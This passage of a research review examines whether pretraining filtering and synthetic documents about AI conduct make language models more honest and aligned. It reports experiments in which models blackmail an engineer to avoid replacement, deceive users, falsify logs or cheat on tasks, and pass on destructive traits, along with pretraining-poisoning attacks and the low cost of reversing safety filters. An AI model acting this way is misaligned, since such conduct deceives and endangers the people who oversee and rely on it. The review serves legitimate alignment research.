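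The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on general tests did not appear to drop. This is a much better trade-off than that of the 2021 toxicity filter, probably because this filter removed a smaller share of the corpus and targeted a narrower topic.

The knowledge was also hard to put back. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on hazardous biology papers, the filtering held up for as many as 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added in post-training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but did not restore hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. However, a filtered model could still answer well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.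 Adding documents full of wrong biology to the training data did not help, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the documents taught them to guess better.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported a more modest result from Anthropic. Filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced a model's accuracy on harmful questions by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, while its useful abilities remained.

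*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) measured how easily somebody could reverse such a filter. The experiment used models that predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. Some were trained without viral proteins or their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. The filter hardly affected predictions about other proteins, but its effect on viral ones grew with model size. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins.

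Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter for each token, it used at most about 0.4% of the computation used for pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with suitable data could also reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. The two studies are more consistent than they seem, because filtering can withstand many more training steps than post-training safeguards and still be inexpensive to reverse.

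The data may be the expensive part. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the hazardous-biology dataset it used, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. By contrast, the false answers needed to make a model dishonest cost almost nothing to write, and a few hundred were enough to make Alpaca much less truthful.

Neither study can settle what filtering would do for honesty, because lying requires little special knowledge. To claim falsely that it has run a set of tests, a model needs only the knowledge it would use to say truthfully that it hasn't. No set of documents teaches only that knowledge. A model can also lie about something that appears only in its prompt, just as the filtered models could use biology that appeared only in their prompts. Filtering could still make a model's beliefs more accurate, even if it doesn't make the model more honest, and the biology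 results suggest that it would work best against false claims found on few pages.

### Removing a disposition

*Deep Ignorance* notes that its success with filtering doesn't fit the results of Maini and colleagues, whose model trained only on the safest documents complied with more harmful requests than one trained on raw text. The paper tested several of their models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning attacks. It suggests that exact facts come from a small set of documents, so a developer can remove them, while propensities such as toxicity or compliance need no exact knowledge and can arise from almost any text. The paper offers this as speculation, but later work by Google DeepMind supports it.

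That work began with a surprising result about where a model's character comes from. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared finished Gemini models with versions that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. The two behaved much alike on tests of safety, cheating and awareness of being tested, so reinforcement learning had apparently added little. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other models.

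Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, reports that removing bad example answers frequently fails to remove bad traits. The researchers studied three traits of Gemini: expressing distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, expressing doubt that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open model, and collected answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and several other models. They then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different combinations of these answers. Doubt about the date depended mainly on 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and blackmail on 540 where an answer involved role-play.

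| Answers to the related prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | yes |
| None, prompts removed | Gemini | yes, almost as much |
| Other models | Gemini | no |
| Gemini | Other models | yes |
| Other models | Other models | little or none |

Removing 5 to 7% of the prompts had almost no effect on the trait, but having another model answer the same prompts eliminated it. The researchers aren't sure why. The remaining answers may contain mild versions of the trait that filters miss, or the model may infer from them what sort of assistant it is and behave accordingly in the situations that were removed, as Marks and colleagues would expect. Either way, after a deletion the model has to work out how to behave in those situations from other data, while good answers show it directly.

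The pattern wasn't universal, as distress depended more on the prompts than on which model answered them. Blackmail also spread more easily than doubt about the date. Blackmail increased even when Gemini answered just 89 of the prompts, less than 1% of the data, and other models answered the rest. Gemini or one of the other models had refused each of those 89 prompts. The results are preliminary, and none of the traits is lying. Doubting the date is closer to a mistaken belief, but it didn't behave like the biology facts that filtering removed cleanly. The protein models differed in this respect too. When Maiwald and colleagues withheld some viral families, the loss stayed mostly within those families, and what the model learned from other families did not make up for it.

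For honesty, this favours replacing bad examples over deleting them. A developer whose corpus is full of evasive customer-service replies could replace them with an honest writer's answers to the same complaints. *Alignment Pretraining* similarly relies on adding documents and doesn't obviously need to filter the whole corpus.

### Corpora full of AI-written text

Google DeepMind's experiment used post-training data in which one model had written all 10,000 answers or a large share of them. By contrast, if a developer removes the fraudulent pages from a pretraining corpus of human writing, the remaining pages were written by other people, so a model is less likely to learn the same trait from them. Filtering might therefore work better in pretraining than it did for Gemini. But this advantage shrinks as more of the corpus comes from a few language models, whether developers added that text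 deliberately or collected it from the web.

A model can pick up traits from another model's text even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. Anthropic calls this subliminal learning, and has proved a theorem about it that applies when the two models share the same starting parameters. A new base model trained from random parameters usually won't meet that condition. This is only partly reassuring, because Gemini 3 Flash picked up traits from Gemini 3.1 Pro even though the two had different starting points. Google DeepMind takes this as evidence that subliminal learning was not the cause, which would mean traits can also pass between models in at least one other way.

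Stricter filters don't reliably help. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers used a keyword filter to remove the obvious cases from the work of a teacher model that preferred destructive actions, then trained student models on the rest. Adding a language model as a second check caught only one bad record in 1,200 and did not reduce the share of the trait passed on (41.8% with the check and 35.5% without it, with large differences between runs). However, students did not inherit the trait when the teacher was destructive only after a trigger phrase.

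Such traits may also outlast the model that first had them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, each trained on number sequences written by the previous one, and found that the preference faded slowly. According to *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), more model-written data can make a hidden trait easier to recover. A preference for owls is harmless and easy to measure, but a habit of overstating what one has done would be harder to find in a corpus, and each document that showed it might pass a fact-check.

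Developers therefore need to check the honesty of the model that writes their synthetic documents as well as the documents themselves. This applies to the moral lessons in Safety Pretraining and to the records that LawZero plans to produce with existing models. If that model has a bad habit, the developer can regenerate the documents with a better model, which worked for Gemini. Nobody can do that for AI-written pages collected from the web, where it is often unclear which model wrote a page, or whether a model wrote it at all.

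## Does what pretraining instils survive post-training?

Few people use a base model directly, so the effect of adding text about honest conduct to the pretraining corpus has to survive post-training. Post-training may not target honesty, and may even reward dishonesty. The most direct tests so far have used documents about how AI systems behave.

### Documents about good and bad AIs

Much of what people write about AI describes machines that deceive or turn on their makers. In January 2026, *Alignment Pretraining* reported a controlled test of whether such text makes a model behave worse when it answers as an AI. The researchers, led by the Cambridge group Geodesic Research, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained them on 50 billion more.

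The researchers trained one model on the unaltered corpus. For another, they used a list of terms such as "HAL 9000" and "OpenAI" to remove about 9% of the pretraining documents. They trained two more on the whole corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice, and the text explains why it rejects the alternative. The AI behaves well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

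The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, the model earns higher rewards by sounding confident when it isn't sure, and must choose whether to carry on or express its doubts. Others concern deception, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The main results are averages over all these topics, so they measure good conduct in general, not honesty alone. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents for each. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

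All the models then had the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on preference comparisons. The researchers also trained some versions on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, and others only in an extra final stage that made up less than 1% of base-model training. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the bad action. The finished models had a system prompt with instructions to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

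| Change to the training text | Base model, covered questions | Base model, textbook questions | Finished model, covered questions | Finished model, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
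| Bad examples at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Good examples at the very end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

After post-training, the model with good examples throughout chose badly on about 9% of the covered questions, compared with 34% for the unaltered model. It did as well on the textbook questions, so it hadn't simply memorised the right answer to each situation. Adding good examples also worked much better than filtering out text about AI. The last row may be the most useful to a developer, because it shows that an existing base model can get most of the benefit from a short extra stage of training.

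The results for bad examples are harder to explain. A model trained on them throughout pretraining ended up better than the unaltered model, but models trained on them late ended up worse. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad conduct easier to correct later, much as Li and colleagues found with toxic text. But the first model's score had already improved early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad examples, and the researchers have no explanation for that.

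Post-training also made the best models slightly worse. This is partly obscured in the table because the finished models were prompted to be honest and the base models were not. When the models were told only that they were AI assistants, the one with good examples throughout chose badly on 12.4% of the covered questions, up from 9.2% before post-training, while the unaltered model improved only from 44.7% to 41.0%. The researchers note that their safety examples dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. The effect of the good examples therefore survived post-training that hardly addressed the behaviour in question, which is an easier test than post-training that rewards some other behaviour.

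Better general training can also achieve what the good examples did. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two ordinary open models of similar size with no such documents added, chose badly on 7.7% and 13.3% of the covered questions when the prompt asked for honesty. They are also more capable, averaging 64% and 66% on a set of general benchmarks where the unaltered model averaged 49%. Good examples may mainly help a weak model recognise which answer a decent assistant would give.

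The average on those benchmarks fell to 45% with good examples throughout and to 47% when they were added late. Most of the larger drop came from two tests of everyday and scientific reasoning. Some of these differences may be chance, because the researchers could afford only one training run per version, at about $35,000 each.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a larger model. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same number of tokens of bad examples, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three to reason, using supervised examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering.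 They left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models ranked as expected. The model given good examples did best, and the one given bad examples did worst. The differences between the models were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models also did much better in absolute terms.

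The order disappeared in more realistic tests. OpenAI ran seven tests in which the model writes a reply in a chat. One measures deception by having each model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI selected because models often deceive the user at that point. Another model then checks its reasoning for deception. Good and bad examples led to similar scores on this test and four others. On the remaining two, the model trained with good examples was less willing to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the model trained with bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

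The deception test comes closer to measuring honesty than any multiple-choice question does, because it shows what a model does when it has a reason to mislead someone. Whether the AIs in the documents were honest made little difference on this test, which counts against this kind of document as a way to instil honesty.

OpenAI also tested the models as agents, for example by giving them programming problems that they could solve only by cheating. The model trained on good examples did best at not falsifying logs and worst at verifying long documents. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

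In the chat tests, models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the copy trained without them. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misconduct of any kind makes the subject more salient to a model, which may then learn good behaviour faster in later training. It also raises the less welcome possibility that the documents made the models better at detecting tests.

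### Why the results differ

The two experiments used the same kind of text but differed in almost everything else.

| | 6.9-billion-parameter models | o4-mini-sized model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or about 500 million late | 340 million tokens |
| When the model read it | throughout, in midtraining or at the very end | after pretraining |
| Other text in the same stage | web text or ordinary midtraining data | none |
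| Post-training | example conversations and preference comparisons, including some safety data | examples and reinforcement learning for reasoning, without safety data |
| How the model answers | picks an option directly | reasons first |
| Tests | two-option questions and personality questionnaires | the same two-option questions, chats and agent tasks |

The amount and timing of the text probably aren't the main reasons. In the smaller models, 500 million tokens of good examples at the very end worked almost as well as ten times that amount spread over the whole run. However, OpenAI's 340 million tokens may have been a much smaller share of its model's total training data, and OpenAI says that more text or earlier insertion might have worked better.

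The choice of tests explains more. On the questions both teams used, their results point in the same direction. The effect disappeared only in chats and agent tasks, which *Alignment Pretraining* didn't include. Its closest equivalent was a set of personality questionnaires, where post-training removed most of the differences between the models. The good examples may therefore have taught the models how an AI should answer a certain kind of question, without much effect on what they do elsewhere. OpenAI's model also scored well on the shared questions without any synthetic documents, which left less room for improvement.

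Reinforcement learning could be another reason, and a later experiment tested it separately. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained a 26-billion-parameter model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then trained it on voyages for which both approaches pick the same crew. They then tested it on voyages for which the two approaches would pick different crews.

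When this later training consisted of supervised examples, a model that had read the charter documents made the charter choice more often than one that had read unrelated text, by 34 percentage points. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often recalled and considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

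This supports the idea that reinforcement learning weakened the effect in OpenAI's model. But it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's scores on the shared questions changed little during reinforcement learning, at least for the models with good examples or none.

### Documents that explain principles

The documents in both experiments showed AIs making choices, with only brief explanations. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried text that explains a model's principles at length. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that follow it, then on ordinary chats. In a fictional scenario where an AI can avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

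Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. They prepared several versions of a small Claude model, with and without the constitution documents, and trained them all in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The versions with the documents continued to do better in tests of blackmail and similar misconduct, in questions about Claude's values and in a broader automated audit. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded good behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

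Their explanation for the original blackmail is that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, so when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do. This supports the case for changing pretraining. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. That fits the idea that the model's good behaviour was tied to the Claude character and didn't extend to AIs in general.

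Stories did not work in every experiment. *Alignment Pretraining* also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion, and found that it helped far less than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The researchers suspected that stories use too many tokens on plot and scenery, or that their small models couldn't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous situation. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories described what the AI was thinking as it decided. Either difference could explain why its stories worked better.

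A small amount of post-training was also very effective. Kutasov and colleagues wrote chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of these chats reduced average misconduct across three test scenarios from 22% to about 1%. Training on about 30 million tokens of an assistant simply declining to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced it only to 15%. These tests differed from the one that produced the fall from 65% to 19%, so the figures can't show which stage works better. But they suggest that a good explanation matters at least as much as the stage at which the model is trained on it.

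Researchers train models on documents of principle in the hope that the models will apply the principles in situations that nobody demonstrated. This matters especially for honesty, since no set of examples can cover every situation where a model might lie. Baines and colleagues tested this approach with a charter of seven clauses. The midtraining documents included all seven, but the later examples demonstrated only five. A 110-billion-parameter model trained on the documents followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that was not. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

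These gains were smaller when the midtraining documents only described the two clauses instead of showing someone applying them. In another test, the researchers taught models the rules of an invented programming language. As fine-tuning on some of the rules continued, the models became less likely to follow the ones that had not been demonstrated. Documents that only state that an assistant should admit its mistakes may therefore have little effect unless the training data also includes examples of an assistant doing so.

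### Early or late, with the same amount of text

Korbak and colleagues could not tell whether early feedback worked better because it came early or because there was more of it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of feedback equal in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted comments into about 10% of the documents. Each comment follows a special marker for the assistant and is a first-person assessment of the preceding text against a written constitution that includes a section on honesty. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.5% of the corpus.

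One model trained on documents with comments throughout pretraining. Another trained on the same documents without comments, then was given the annotated documents near the end and learned only from the comments. Both therefore learned from the same tokens. All models then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations whose answers express the same values as the comments.

The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the conversations had targeted. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or keep quiet so that patients can still get the drug. The model with early comments chose risky actions such as deception about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late ones. It also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. In smaller models trained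 on a fifth as much text, these advantages were only about 4 and 7 points.

The dilemmas also show which values a model puts first. Models trained on the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest out of 16 values, while all the others favoured learning and creativity. This is the best evidence so far that text added early in pretraining can make a finished model give more weight to truthfulness. But the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to two prepared answers, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. A model that gives the honest answer a higher probability may still lie in a conversation, which the experiment did not test.

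Late comments worked as well as early ones, or better, for resistance to attacks that try to extract harmful answers. Timing seems to affect a model's values more than its refusals. This may also explain why *Alignment Pretraining*, whose questions are more straightforward, found late documents almost as good as early ones.

The link between the assistant and the character in the comments, which Minder and colleagues call "persona binding", was fragile. When they replaced their own post-training answers with the original answers from public datasets, the early comments no longer improved choices in the dilemmas, although the advantage on constitution questions depended much less on which answers were used. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, Minder, Jiao and colleagues found that the comments stopped helping against attacks if post-training used a different marker for the assistant's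 turn, but the marker made little difference in the larger study.

When post-training did match, some of what the model had learned from the comments carried over without further demonstration. The researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions to which that article applied. The model with early comments still cited the article at 21% of its usual rate, while a model without comments never did. The comparison slightly favours the model with early comments, because the other model had no way to learn that the article existed. Citing an article is also easier than following it. Still, the finished assistant must have learned those citations from the pretraining comments.

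The advantage in values held up when the researchers varied the share of safety conversations in post-training from 0 to 60%. They did not use reinforcement learning, which they name as the main open question about persona binding. Given what happened in OpenAI's model, their results for ordinary post-training shouldn't be used to predict what would happen in a modern reasoning model.

### The pull back towards pretraining

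If a finished model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour, honesty instilled in pretraining should last longer than honesty added afterwards. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models do have this tendency, which they call elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset gets worse by an amount that depends on the dataset's size:

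$$\Delta_{\text{post}} \sim \frac{|D_{\text{pre}}|}{|D_{\text{post}}|}\,\Delta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here Δ is the loss of fit, |D| is the amount of data, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. With 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 4 billion of post-training, roughly the amounts in *Alignment Pretraining*, the fit to the post-training data would worsen about 125 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on both but stretches the weaker one further.

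The theorem assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, regardless of training order, so it offers no reason why a lesson should last longer because it came first. Under the theorem, how well a lesson lasts depends on how much text teaches it, and a few billion tokens about honest AIs are a small part of a large corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* found strong results for examples added late in training, so the amount of text can't be the only thing that matters.

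In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained the earlier versions on the later versions' answers and the later versions on the earlier versions' answers. Training a later version to answer like an earlier one was easier in every case, including for models fine-tuned on TruthfulQA. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the training loss was 0.20 from the last version back to the first and 0.25 in the other direction. But the later versions had already had more training, which might lower their loss for reasons unrelated to elasticity.

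Another experiment gave models between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe replies, followed by up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe examples started out best but deteriorated fastest and ended up worst. The theory's explanation, as summarised in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), is that more thorough alignment moves a model further from its pretrained state and so creates a stronger pull back. Ji and colleagues found that the initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

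Later tests had mixed results. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers trained their finished models on 728 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programs. The models stayed at about their post-training level rather than drifting back towards their base models. This was a mild test, though, because the questions came from the midtraining data and the programs from the post-training data. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry lessons, every model got worse on values and on resistance to attacks. Those with early comments still scored higher on values but had no clear advantage against attacks. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety conversations reversed most of the decline in all the models, and this takes much less training than a new round of pretraining.

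The effects of harmful text can persist in the same way. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data that included a small amount of deliberately harmful text. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, three of four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect after post-training, including one that biased what the model claimed to be true. The attack that failed was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, which safety training directly opposes. This suggests that the effects of pretraining persist when later training does not counteract them. The effects of the good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* also survived post-training that had little to do with them.

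### When later training points the other way

Post-training usually affects honesty. Preference comparisons can reward flattery, and tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing. Honesty instilled in pretraining would therefore have to survive at least some examples that contradict it.

Baines and colleagues tested this in their invented world of trading voyages. They midtrained the 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher breaks the charter to save money, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

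The reverse also happened, though less strongly. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time after training in which 2% of the examples showed a dispatcher following the charter. Midtraining on up to a billion tokens didn't prevent such reversals. After the examples of saving money, models also became more sensitive to price, following the charter less often the more it cost.

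In conversation, the model that had stopped following the charter seemed unchanged. It knew the clauses, and it said it preferred following rules to making a profit about as often as the model that still obeyed the charter. An equivalent failure of honesty would be a model that speaks sincerely about the importance of admitting mistakes and then reports that its failing program works. A developer who only asked the model about its values would miss this.

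The charter is fictional, so nothing else in the model's training supported it. A model might give up honesty less easily, because people praise and explain it throughout ordinary text. But the examples that contradict honesty may also exceed 2%, and nobody labels them as such. Baines and colleagues mention a similar finding by Cho and colleagues, in which midtraining on a constitution helped in several settings, but less when the model had to resist active pressure. Ren and colleagues use that same situation to test for lies.

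Fine-tuning on bad advice is a harsher test. *Alignment Pretraining* fine-tuned its four main models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, finance or extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and the one given good examples throughout pretraining had no consistent advantage. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that a model whose good traits came from reinforcement learning kept most of its good behaviour after training on bad medical advice. The two studies' models and tests were too different for a direct comparison.
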